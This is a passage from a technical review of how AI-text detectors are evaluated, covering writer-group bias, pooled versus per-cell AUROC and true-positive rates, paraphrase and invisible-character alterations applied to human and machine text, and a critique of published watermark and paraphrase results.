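Researchers also disagree about whether better training could remove the bias. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained detectors largely measure how typical a text is, as likelihood methods do. If so, correcting for the bias would also remove much of the evidence the detector needs. Al Ali and colleagues found that their Czech detectors worked well without relying on perplexity, which suggests the problem isn't inevitable in every language.

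Some apparent differences between groups may come from the conditions they write under. Kirichenko suggests that strict rules about form make human text look more machine-like, so groups that mostly write under such rules will have more false positives. Text length can have a similar effect. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts under 300 words.

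Chambers and Kelley checked whether text length explained a difference in how often a detector flagged two groups of posts. They ran OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums. It flagged 1.9% of the first group and 1.5% of the second. Shorter posts were more likely to be flagged, and those from the autism forums were shorter on average. But when the researchers kept only posts of more than 300 words and cut each to exactly 300, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%, so length doesn't explain the gap. The groups are approximate, since anyone can post in either kind of forum, and some recent posts may be machine-written.

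A tester should compare groups of writers on the same task and at the same length, using one threshold for everyone. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors, covers seven characteristics: demographics, age, school grade, dialect, formality, political leaning and topic. Checking them all takes a lot of human writing. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a detector wrongly flags 2% of one group's texts and 1% of another's, a tester needs about 2,300 texts from each group.

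## Reading scores when originals and paraphrases are pooled

Researchers who test a detector on all four cells often report one pooled score, combining originals and paraphrases into a single human class and a single machine class. Two identities connect this score to the cells, and readers can use them to work out what the pooled score may obscure and sometimes to check a published table without the texts.

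### Two identities

Suppose a detector flags 135 of 150 machine originals and 45 of 150 machine paraphrases at the same threshold. It has caught 180 of 300 machine texts, or 60%, which is halfway between 90% and 30%. If v is the share of originals among the machine texts, then

pooled TPR = v × TPR(originals) + (1 − v) × TPR(paraphrases)

Similarly, the pooled false positive rate is a weighted average of the rates in the two human cells. Both formulas require the same threshold for all texts.

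AUROC is a share of all human–machine pairs. With 150 texts in each cell there are 300 × 300 = 90,000 such pairs, and every pair joins one human cell to one machine cell. If u is the share of originals among the human texts, and A(H, M) is the AUROC for one human cell against one machine cell, then

pooled AUROC = uv × A(human originals, machine originals)
+ u(1 − v) × A(human originals, machine paraphrases)
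+ (1 − u)v × A(human paraphrases, machine originals)
+ (1 − u)(1 − v) × A(human paraphrases, machine paraphrases)

If the cells are the same size, each weight is a quarter. Fairness research uses the same idea. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) compared positive cases from one group with negative cases from another to audit scores such as predictions of reoffending. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) gives the four-term formula.

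### How a good pooled score hides a failing cell

Take an invented detector that gives five texts in each cell these scores:

| Cell | Scores |
|---|---|
| Human originals | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 |
| Human paraphrases | 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 |
| Machine originals | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 |
| Machine paraphrases | 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.58, 0.62 |

Three of the four comparisons have a perfect AUROC of 1. But when human paraphrases are compared with machine paraphrases, the machine text scores higher in only 11 of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.44. The pooled AUROC is still high, at (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.44) / 4 = 0.86, even though the detector can't tell human paraphrases from machine paraphrases. If human paraphrases made up only a tenth of the human class, the weight of this comparison would fall from 0.25 to 0.05 and the pooled AUROC would rise to 0.97.

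A threshold just above 0.60 flags one of the ten human texts and six of the ten machine texts, so the pooled FPR is 10% and the pooled TPR is 60%. Taken separately, originals have an FPR of 0% and a TPR of 100%, while paraphrases have an FPR and a TPR of 20%. A paraphrase is therefore equally likely to be flagged whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Real detectors show the same problem. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on HART, a benchmark of human and machine drafts with edited versions of each. Their own detector, CPD, scores each token twice with the same language model, once with all the preceding text and once with only the preceding token. It then measures whether the extra context raised the token's probability by more than expected under the model.

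HART's cells differ from the usual four, but the arithmetic is the same. A machine rewrote the edited human drafts, which this test labels human. A model, a software tool or a person reworded the machine drafts. TPRs in the table are at a 5% FPR.

| Human texts | Machine texts | CPD AUROC | CPD TPR | Binoculars AUROC | Binoculars TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Unedited | 0.983 | 93.0% | 0.911 | 85.8% |
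| Edited | Unedited | 0.908 | 65.9% | 0.843 | 60.7% |
| Unedited | Edited | 0.908 | 73.7% | 0.623 | 39.0% |
| Edited | Edited | 0.767 | 45.3% | 0.448 | 9.1% |
| Mean of the four | | 0.892 | 69.5% | 0.706 | 48.6% |
| Reported pool | | 0.892 | 62.4% | 0.706 | 43.8% |

For all eight detectors, the mean of the four AUROCs matches the reported pooled AUROC to within rounding. Binoculars is very good on unedited texts and slightly worse than guessing when both the human and LLM texts are edited, but its pooled AUROC of 0.706 makes it look mediocre.

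The TPRs don't average this way because each comparison sets its own threshold on its own human texts. The pooled threshold must lie between the thresholds for the two human cells, which gives a range for the pooled TPR instead of an exact value. CPD detects an average of 83.3% of the two kinds of machine text when unedited human texts set the threshold, and 55.6% when edited ones do. The pooled TPR of 62.4% falls between them.

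The second identity also helps explain the effect of changing the labels. Tang and colleagues regrouped the same scores by who produced the final wording, so that edited human drafts counted as machine text and reworded machine drafts as human. CPD's AUROC fell from 0.892, the highest of the eight, to 0.655, the lowest. Regrouping swapped the labels in the comparison between edited human drafts and reworded machine drafts, which alone changed that comparison's AUROC from 0.767 to 0.233.

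Even a single table cell can combine results for different kinds of text. Across all of HART's reworded machine drafts, with the threshold set on unedited human texts, CPD caught 73.7% and Fast-DetectGPT 38.9%. But among drafts of 300 to 500 tokens that people had reworded, Fast-DetectGPT caught 80.2% and CPD 69.3%. In another test, on 6,000 machine drafts from a different benchmark, CPD's TPR was 65.6% both before and after a model revised the drafts. After revision, however, the TPR was 99.9% for drafts the model had expanded, 53.6% for those it had condensed and 44.9% for those it had polished.

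### What happens when the human texts change

Testers sometimes keep the machine texts and replace the human originals with human paraphrases. AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR can then move in opposite directions. In this invented example, there are 100 texts of each kind:

| Score | Human originals | Human paraphrases | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
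| 0.40 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 97 | 0 | 0 |

Against human originals, the AUROC is 0.976, because 97 of the 100 score below every machine text. But a 1% limit on false positives allows only one, so the threshold has to be above the three originals that score 0.90, and the TPR is 20%. Against human paraphrases, the AUROC drops to 0.70, because 30 machine texts now score below every human one. But the threshold can drop to just above 0.40, and the TPR rises to 70%.

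The machine texts and their scores are the same in both tests. AUROC changed because it depends on every human score, while the TPR at 1% FPR depends on the few highest. A user who kept the threshold above 0.90 would still catch 20% of machine texts, whichever human texts the tester chose. The rise from 20% to 70% shows that no human paraphrase scores as high as the three highest-scoring originals, which is useful to know about false positives but doesn't mean that detection improved.

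On HART, CPD's AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.767 and its TPR from 73.7% to 45.3% when model-edited human texts replaced the unedited ones. The reworded machine drafts were the same in both tests. The editing had raised the human texts' scores, including the highest ones.

### Detection results on HLPC

Lau and Zubiaga ran both kinds of comparison on HLPC, the corpus they built mostly from existing pairs of similar human texts. They used OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on unwatermarked machine texts and a green-list detector on watermarked ones. The table gives averages over the four source datasets and two generators. One column compares human originals with machine paraphrases only, and another compares human paraphrases with machine paraphrases only. The full pool contains all four cells.

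| Machine paraphrases | AUROC: human originals | AUROC: human paraphrases | AUROC: full pool | TPR at 1% FPR: human originals | TPR at 1% FPR: human paraphrases | TPR at 1% FPR: full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark, DIPPER, round 1 | 0.908 | 0.883 | 0.884 | 28.5% | 35.8% | 37.9% |
| No watermark, DIPPER, round 5 | 0.878 | 0.843 | 0.867 | 13.8% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| No watermark, BART, round 1 | 0.873 | 0.839 | 0.874 | 20.9% | 28.4% | 31.3% |
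| No watermark, BART, round 5 | 0.876 | 0.842 | 0.874 | 20.1% | 27.6% | 34.1% |
| Watermark, DIPPER, round 1 | 0.652 | 0.678 | 0.636 | 10.0% | 11.7% | 20.9% |
| Watermark, DIPPER, round 5 | 0.512 | 0.541 | 0.587 | 1.9% | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| Watermark, BART, round 1 | 0.825 | 0.840 | 0.706 | 44.5% | 46.7% | 31.5% |
| Watermark, BART, round 5 | 0.797 | 0.813 | 0.700 | 39.8% | 42.6% | 30.7% |

For text without a watermark, using human paraphrases instead of human originals lowered the AUROC by 0.025 to 0.035 and raised the TPR by 3 to 8 percentage points. This is a mild form of the pattern in the invented example. The paper concludes that both measures rose slightly in all comparisons with machine paraphrases, but this is inconsistent with its own AUROC averages.

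The detector gave each machine text the same score in both comparisons, so the TPR probably rose because the highest-scoring human paraphrases scored lower than the highest-scoring originals. Lau and Zubiaga instead take the higher TPR as a sign that human paraphrases help the detector find machine text at a low false positive rate. If the top paraphrases did score lower, a threshold set on human originals would flag fewer than 1% of the human paraphrases, and people who reword their own writing would be falsely flagged less often.

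Even that interpretation is uncertain, because changing the human texts also changed their length. The effect was largest in XSum, whose summaries are far shorter than its articles. In comparisons with machine originals from XSum, the AUROC fell by 0.142 and the TPR rose by 24 points. Lau and Zubiaga suggest that human paraphrases may resemble machine text in meaning and context, but the difference in length between an article and a one-sentence summary is a simpler explanation.

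With a watermark, the choice of human texts should hardly matter. Both human cells contain unmarked text, so their z-scores should be near zero with about the same spread. The averages in the table fit this, differing by at most 0.03 in AUROC and 3 points in TPR. The TPR rose by 23.4 points in the comparison with watermarked machine originals from QQP, but this is probably chance, because the threshold depends on only one or two of the 150 human texts.

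Five rounds of DIPPER brought the watermark detector's performance close to chance, while BART, which often copied its input, lowered it much less. Results again differed between sources in ways the averages don't show. On GPT-2 texts from MRPC, the AUROC was still about 0.98 after five rounds of BART, compared with an average of around 0.80.

### What the full pool adds

The largest reported improvement is for watermarked text after five rounds of DIPPER. The TPR was 0.019 in the test that used only human originals and machine paraphrases and 0.185 with the full pool, an increase of 874%, or about 17 percentage points. Lau and Zubiaga conclude that using the full set is "significantly effective" in improving detection under repeated paraphrasing.

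But half the machine texts in the full pool are originals, which should be easier to catch. The pooled TPR of 18.5% is the average of the TPRs for the two machine cells, so those add up to 37%. The pooled threshold lies between the thresholds from the two human cells, each of which catches about 2% of the paraphrases, so it should also catch about 2%. That leaves about 35% for the originals. On this calculation, the detector still misses 98% of the paraphrases, and the score rose because the pool includes originals that are easier to catch.

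The same applies to unwatermarked text after five rounds of DIPPER, where the TPR rose from 13.8% to 29.0%. The originals would have a TPR of about 43% and the paraphrases about 15%. Adding texts to a test can't improve a ready-made detector, although Lau and Zubiaga call the full set a "better method" than using only human originals.

By contrast, BART's watermarked texts had a lower TPR in the pool than against either human cell. The table also overstates these drops because it divides each by the new value instead of the old one. The drop in AUROC from 0.840 to 0.706 is 16%, not the reported 18.98%, and the drop in TPR from 46.7% to 31.5% is 33%, not 48.25%. A more serious question is how adding unparaphrased machine texts could lower the score at all.

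### Checking the watermark results

The second identity makes it possible to calculate the missing AUROCs. In the first round of BART, the watermarked paraphrases had AUROCs of 0.825 against human originals and 0.840 against human paraphrases, and the pooled AUROC was 0.706. If the cells are equal, the two comparisons that involve machine originals must have a mean of

(4 × 0.706 − 0.825 − 0.840) / 2 = 0.58

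The same calculation for every row gives these implied AUROCs for machine originals:

| | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark, DIPPER | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| No watermark, BART | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Watermark, DIPPER | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Watermark, BART | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The machine originals and human texts don't depend on the paraphraser or the round, so the four values for unwatermarked text should agree with each other, and so should the four for watermarked text. The unwatermarked values nearly agree and are plausible, but the watermarked values vary more and are far too low. Lau and Zubiaga report that when they tested watermarked machine originals directly, 87.5% of the comparisons had an AUROC above 0.85, so the mean would be at least 0.74 even if all the others had scored zero.

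The implied values would also mean that BART strengthened the watermark, since its paraphrases have AUROCs of 0.797 to 0.840. BART has no access to the green list, so its paraphrasing should weaken the signal where it reworded the text and leave it unchanged where it copied the text.

Appendix C of the paper plots the curves for the full pool by source and generator but doesn't explain the discrepancy. The abstract of the 2025 journal version, by Lau and Zubiaga, repeats the main conclusion that human paraphrases raise TPR at 1% FPR but may lower AUROC and accuracy.

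The full pool may have mixed the four sources, in which case the identity would also need AUROCs for pairs such as a human news article and a machine tweet. But mixing sources shouldn't lower a watermark detector's AUROC this much, because unmarked text should have a z-score near zero whatever its source. Scoring some of the originals with the wrong watermark settings or tokenizer could produce values like these, though nothing in the paper confirms this. Until someone recalculates the scores from the texts, the pooled watermark results are unreliable, including the 874% gain and the apparent harm from BART.

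### Whether to train detectors on human paraphrases

Lau and Zubiaga recommend including human paraphrases in the training data of detectors meant for settings where paraphrasing is common, such as academic publishing. This may be good advice, but they didn't test it, because they scored texts with ready-made detectors and trained none. Adding a text to a test set changes the threshold or the average, which doesn't predict how adding it to the training data would change the detector itself.

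Half their results also come from a watermark detector, which counts green tokens and needs no training examples. They suggest that a system could first identify the watermark and the paraphraser, then decide whether to include human paraphrases in training. In practice, a developer would have to train several detectors in advance and choose one for each text. The main reason for this extra step is that DIPPER and BART differ in the pooled watermark results, which are the ones that fail the check.

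A direct test would start with one training set of human originals, machine originals and machine paraphrases. The researcher would train two copies of the same classifier, adding human paraphrases to one copy's data and an equal number of new human originals to the other's. The two groups of added texts would need similar lengths and subjects, so that extra data or shorter texts couldn't explain any benefit. People would have to write the human paraphrases by rewording originals, since most of HLPC's human pairs are independent texts on the same subject.

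The researcher would then set each classifier's threshold on the same separate human texts. Both classifiers would score new source items from all four cells, including machine paraphrases from a program that neither had seen in training. If the advice is right, the classifier trained on human paraphrases should flag fewer new human paraphrases without catching fewer machine ones. The researcher would need to repeat the training several times, because results can vary a lot between runs.

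The closest published test uses machine rewording. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), who work for Pangram, ran human documents and matched machine documents through commercial rewriting tools and added the results to a classifier's training data. They labeled each reworded text as human or machine according to its original author, so that the classifier would learn to ignore rewording. The table shows the classifier's results on student essays, with TPRs for reworded machine essays and FPRs for ordinary human essays.

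| Reworded texts in the training data | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at the default threshold | FPR at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.74% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| Machine only | 96.83% | 95.6% | 3.2% |
| Human and machine | 98.26% | 97.5% | 3.5% |

At the same 5% false positive rate, training on reworded text improved detection by only 2.5 points, because the original classifier already caught nearly all the reworded essays once it was allowed more false positives. The gain looked much larger at the default threshold, from 73.1% to 97.5%, but the false positive rate also rose more than tenfold.

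Including reworded human text accounts for 1.4 of those points. That is some support for training on reworded text from both humans and LLMs, but Masrour and colleagues give margins of 0.5 and 0.6 points for the two rates, and a second training run might change the difference. They also don't report how often the classifier flags reworded human essays, which is where the extra training data should help most.

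No study appears to have compared training detectors with and without paraphrases written by people. Zha and colleagues later reused HLPC's human texts in PADBen but did not train the detectors on their data, saying they lacked the resources for fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues, also in later work, added paraphrases to their training data to make their detector rely less on surface features, but generated them with DIPPER rather than using ones written by people.

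### A template for reporting the results

A results table should have one row per cell, followed by the pools, with the same threshold for every row. The tester sets the threshold beforehand on separate human texts, as Shill and Nandi did, and states what kinds of text those were. The template below is filled in with invented results for 500 source items, using a threshold set to flag 1% of human originals.

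| Cell | Texts | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 500 | 5 | FPR 1.0% | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| Human paraphrases | 500 | 20 | FPR 4.0% | 2.5% to 6.1% |
| Machine originals | 500 | 450 | TPR 90.0% | 87.0% to 92.5% |
| Machine paraphrases | 500 | 300 | TPR 60.0% | 55.6% to 64.3% |
| All human texts | 1,000 | 25 | FPR 2.5% | from resampling source items |
| All machine texts | 1,000 | 750 | TPR 75.0% | from resampling source items |

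A pooled table would show only the last two rows, so the reader would not learn that this detector is four times as likely to flag a person's text after the person has reworded it. Because the texts are matched, the tester can also report the difference between the two human rows with its own interval, much as Park and colleagues report the change in false positive rate between the original and edited versions of each document.

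Human text rewritten by a machine needs a separate row outside both pools. That row should report the share of texts the detector flagged, without calling them true or false positives. Machine text reworded by people belongs in the machine class but also needs its own row, as does each paraphrasing program and each number of paraphrasing rounds. Every row should give the median length of its texts.

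A second table gives the AUROC for each human cell against each machine cell, the pooled AUROC, and each cell's share of the pool. Readers can then recompute the pooled AUROC as a weighted average of the AUROCs for the cell pairs. If the result differs from the reported pooled AUROC by more than rounding error, the tester probably used different texts for the two calculations or made a scoring mistake.

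## Applying the same alterations to human and machine text

A robustness test measures how well a detector works on altered text, such as paraphrases. Researchers usually alter only the machine texts and compare them with unaltered human ones. Every altered text is then machine-written, so the effects of authorship and alteration on the score can't be separated, and the detector can look much better or much worse than it is. A corpus whose only paraphrases are machine-written has the same problem.

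### How the usual test developed

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIPPER, the paraphraser that Lau and Zubiaga later used. At a 1% false positive rate, DetectGPT, the predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT, detected 70.3% of GPT2-XL texts before paraphrasing but only 4.6% after the heaviest paraphrasing. The researchers used the human texts only to set the detection threshold, so the false positive rate is 1% in every row of the results.

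One of their detectors, RankGen, instead caught more of the paraphrases (28.5%) than of the originals (13.5%). Krishna and colleagues attributed this to the paraphrases being poorer continuations of the prompt. They had no paraphrased human texts to check whether RankGen would flag those more often too.

RAID includes paraphrasing with DIPPER among its eleven standard alterations, and some detectors again caught more texts after paraphrasing than before. At a 5% false positive rate, the detection rate rose from 85.0% to 96.7% for the commercial detector Originality and from 56.7% to 72.9% for a RoBERTa classifier, while the rate for Binoculars barely changed. Dugan and colleagues suggest that the paraphraser made the texts more like the RoBERTa classifier's training data. RAID also contains altered copies of its human texts, but the paper reports robustness results only for the machine texts.

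Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *DetectRL*, also tested the reverse case, comparing altered human texts with unaltered machine texts. The table gives AUROCs for a log-likelihood detector when the alterations were spelling errors and word substitutions.

| Texts altered | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.89 |
| Machine texts only | 0.36 |
| Human texts only | 1.00 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that such errors bring out features of human writing that detectors use. A simpler explanation is that errors make any text less predictable, so the detector scores it as more human, whoever wrote it.

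### Altering both classes

In October 2026, Shill and Nandi reported a test that applies each alteration to both classes. If S is the detector's score, H and M are the untouched human and machine texts, and Hₐ and Mₐ are the same texts after alteration a, then

one-sided AUROC = AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

two-sided AUROC = AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

They drew 1,440 human and 720 machine texts from each of RAID and DetectRL and ran nine detectors: Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT with three different scoring models, Lastde (a newer likelihood method), log-likelihood, log-rank, RADAR, and a RoBERTa classifier trained on HC3. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of untouched human texts and kept it the same for every alteration, so any large rise in false positives comes from the alterations.

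| | RAID | DetectRL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector–alteration pairs | 99 | 63 | 162 |
| One-sided AUROC higher than on untouched text | 22 | 17 | 39 |
| Significantly higher | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| Two-sided AUROC significantly higher | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-sided AUROC significantly lower | 39 | 54 | 93 |

Chance alone would produce about four significant losses in 162 comparisons, so 93 is far too many to be noise. The comparisons aren't independent, though, because three of the nine detectors are versions of the same method.

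Shill and Nandi also measured how far each alteration moves a class's average score, as a multiple of the original gap between human and machine averages. If Δ(H) and Δ(M) are these shifts, with positive values meaning more machine-like, the gap after the alteration is

one-sided: 1 + Δ(M)

two-sided: 1 + Δ(M) − Δ(H)

Replacing words with synonyms changed log-likelihood scores on RAID by −0.93 for machine text and −0.77 for human text. The gap between the two classes' scores is 0.07 when only the machine text is altered, and 0.84 when both are. The AUROC is 0.75 on untouched text, 0.51 when only the machine text is altered, and 0.73 when both are. The detector could still rank the two classes almost as well as before, but the usual test, which alters only the machine text, would make it look as if the detector were guessing.

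But the old threshold may no longer work even when the two-sided AUROC is good. At that threshold, the detector's true positive rate fell from 21% to 9% because the machine texts' scores had dropped. A tester needs the two-sided AUROC to measure how well the classes can still be separated, and the false positive and false negative rates at a fixed threshold to measure how often a user would get wrong results.

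### Binoculars and one round of paraphrasing

The results for Binoculars on RAID show how misleading a single number can be:

| | Untouched | After DIPPER |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided AUROC | 0.854 | 0.935 |
| Two-sided AUROC | 0.854 | 0.81 |
| Machine texts flagged | 74% | 68% |
| Human texts flagged | 0.8% | 14% |

After paraphrasing, Binoculars catches fewer machine texts and flags about 200 of the 1,440 human texts, when a 1% false positive rate would mean about 14. Its one-sided AUROC improves despite this. Shill and Nandi count the paraphrased human texts as human, which is disputed. If 5% of incoming texts were machine-written and every text, human or machine, had been paraphrased with DIPPER, only about 20% of flags would be correct, compared with 80% for untouched text.

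The AUROC can rise while the catch rate falls because paraphrasing made the machine scores more uniform. Before paraphrasing, some machine texts scored like human ones, especially those from base models with sampling. DIPPER probably replaced their unusual wording with its own more predictable wording, which raised their scores above those of most unaltered human texts. Some other machine texts that had scored above the threshold dropped below it.

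Shill and Nandi's conclusions that DIPPER no longer evades most detectors and that it lowers the catch rate of all nine do not hold in every case. On RAID, DIPPER greatly reduced the catch rates of log-likelihood (from 21% to 6%) and Lastde (from 41% to 18%). On DetectRL, it raised the catch rates of five detectors, including Binoculars (from 73% to 78%). It raised false positives more consistently. On DetectRL, Binoculars flagged 8% of the paraphrased human texts and RADAR flagged 12%.

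### The paraphraser's signature and the generator's

Shill and Nandi propose that a paraphraser leaves its own signature on every text it rewrites. The results for human texts support this explanation, since Binoculars scored them as more machine-like after DIPPER paraphrased them.

Attempts to undo paraphrasing provide further evidence. In *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) trained a model on three open models' paraphrases of Reddit comments to recover something like the original text. They then tested it on human-written Reddit comments that GPT-4 had paraphrased. It raised the average overlap with the original wording from 0.21 to 0.26 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain is small, but it suggests that different paraphrasers have some habits in common.

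They then used a classifier to find paraphrased texts and applied the model to those before running seven ordinary detectors. The average AUROC over three datasets rose from 0.70 to 0.82. The paper describes this as a 22% improvement, which is the average relative gain, not percentage points. Paraphrased human texts counted as human, so the detectors couldn't succeed merely by flagging every paraphrase. However, all the machine texts were paraphrased but only half the human texts were, so a program that detected only paraphrasing would still have an AUROC of 0.75.

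It is harder to establish whether the generator's signature also survives. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, trained simple classifiers on features such as short sequences of words and parts of speech. Paraphrasing with DIPPER lowered the classifiers' F1 from 0.992 to 0.761, or to 0.848 with features from the language model BERT. The drop shows that generator fingerprints survive paraphrasing only in part, although Shill and Nandi cite the study as evidence that they survive.

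*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) compared Binoculars with StyleDetect, which measures how similar a text's style is to that of 100 known machine texts. The table gives AUROCs for Reddit comments.

| Alteration of the machine texts | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| DIPPER | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Paraphrasing by GPT-4o-mini | 0.68 | 0.99 |
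| Rewriting in another author's style | 0.92 | 0.87 |

A paraphraser's signature can evidently shift Binoculars' results in either direction. StyleDetect performed well throughout, but unlike Binoculars, it had examples of the generators' unaltered output. A second detector, based on meaning, had the same examples and did much worse, so the examples alone don't explain StyleDetect's performance.

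However, the human comments in this comparison were untouched. StyleDetect may have detected the generator, or features that any model's rewriting would add, even to human text. Paraphrasing the human comments too would help distinguish these possibilities. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by comparing models with one another instead of with people. They found detectable fingerprints even between adaptations of the same base model, and tested how well these fingerprints persisted after removing surface cues and paraphrasing the outputs.

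The two-sided AUROC is more direct evidence because DIPPER has rewritten both classes, so the traces it leaves are in every text and can't by themselves separate the classes. Binoculars' AUROC of 0.81, only slightly below the original 0.854, must therefore come mostly from differences that existed before the paraphrasing.

The result depends on how the texts are rewritten, though. In a separate experiment, Shill and Nandi paraphrased 100 human and 100 machine texts five times each and scored the paraphrases instead of the originals, hoping to make detection more robust. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81. They present this as the opposite of Rivera Soto and colleagues' result with the inversion model, but that model tries to undo existing paraphrasing rather than add more.

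### Invisible characters and text cleaning

Some alterations change a file without changing what a reader sees, such as adding invisible characters or extra spaces, or replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet. The detector then receives different tokens, which can change its scores enormously.

When invisible characters were added only to the machine texts in RAID, log-likelihood's AUROC rose from 0.752 to 0.996. When they were added to the human texts as well, its AUROC was 0.576 and it flagged 98% of the human texts. On DetectRL, it flagged all 1,440 human texts. High accuracy on ordinary text does not protect a detector from this error. Fast-DetectGPT did better on unaltered text with two Falcon-7B models than with GPT-Neo, but with the Falcon models it flagged 99.9% of the altered human texts in RAID, compared with 2% with GPT-Neo.

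These rates are a worst case, because RAID's alteration puts invisible characters throughout the text. Someone who copies a paragraph from a web page might pick up a few, and Shill and Nandi didn't test how many cause a false positive.

Routine cleaning before scoring reverses most of the damage. Shill and Nandi's program removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters with ordinary ones, and reduces repeated spaces to one. Removing the invisible characters lowered log-likelihood's false positive rate on RAID from 98.5% back to 1.0%. Catch rates returned to at least 86% of their original level for look-alike letters and at least 90% for extra spaces. Cleaning can't restore substituted words or undo a paraphrase, because the altered text doesn't show the original wording.

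Cleaning can also cause errors. Using a much longer list of look-alike letters changed 15% of the untouched RAID documents and raised the false positive rate on untouched human text for four of the nine detectors. The shorter list changed 3% of the documents and did not raise the rate for any detector. A tester should therefore run the cleaning program on all texts, including those used to set the threshold, and report both what the program does and the false positive rate on ordinary human text. Otherwise, two papers may report very different robustness for the same detector only because one cleaned its texts.

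### Which edits to human text to test

Few people run their own writing through a paraphraser from 2023, so the 14% figure for Binoculars doesn't estimate how often it wrongly flags human writing in practice. Both corpora also date from 2024, and newer generators could change all the rates. The one-sided test would still confound authorship with alteration, whatever the generator or paraphraser. The gains under DIPPER also don't show that detectors can withstand rewriting in general. In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, Shportko and Verbitsky (2025) found that a tool built to defeat detectors lowered Binoculars' F1 from 0.750 to 0.553.

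A test for everyday use should replace DIPPER with the edits that people actually make. The most important of these is probably correction by a language model. On DetectRL, Binoculars flagged 14% of human texts after a model had polished them. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Saha and Feizi had Llama-2-7B make extremely minor edits to human texts, after which Pangram flagged 42.6% and GPTZero 64.7%. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64–80% of abstracts that a model had refined, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. Some recent abstracts may have contained AI text before refinement, but neither detector flagged any of the unrefined abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

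The test should also include translation, since many people draft in their first language. DetectRL includes back-translation, in which a program translates a text into another language and back again. After back-translation, RADAR flagged 43% of machine texts and 37% of human ones, so its verdict was almost no evidence of authorship. Its one-sided AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956, but its two-sided AUROC was 0.554. Binoculars flagged almost no human texts but caught only 9% of the machine ones. Back-translation only approximates the way people use translation, and a better test would translate texts that people wrote in another language.

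Professional editing needs its own test because detectors react to it differently. Park and colleagues found that the change in score was related to how heavily the editor had revised the text, and that the change was large enough to matter in practice for 7 of 13 detectors. Grammar checkers are a gap in the evidence. Shill and Nandi cite grammar correction as a routine change to human text, but none of their alterations reproduces it. Testing small changes seems less urgent because British spellings, common misspellings and missing articles left every detector's false positive rate on RAID at 2% or below.

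The tester should apply each edit to human and machine texts with the same program and settings. The tester should also measure how much the edit changes each class, because language models tend to rewrite human text more heavily than their own. If people do the editing, the same editors should work on both classes without knowing which texts are which.
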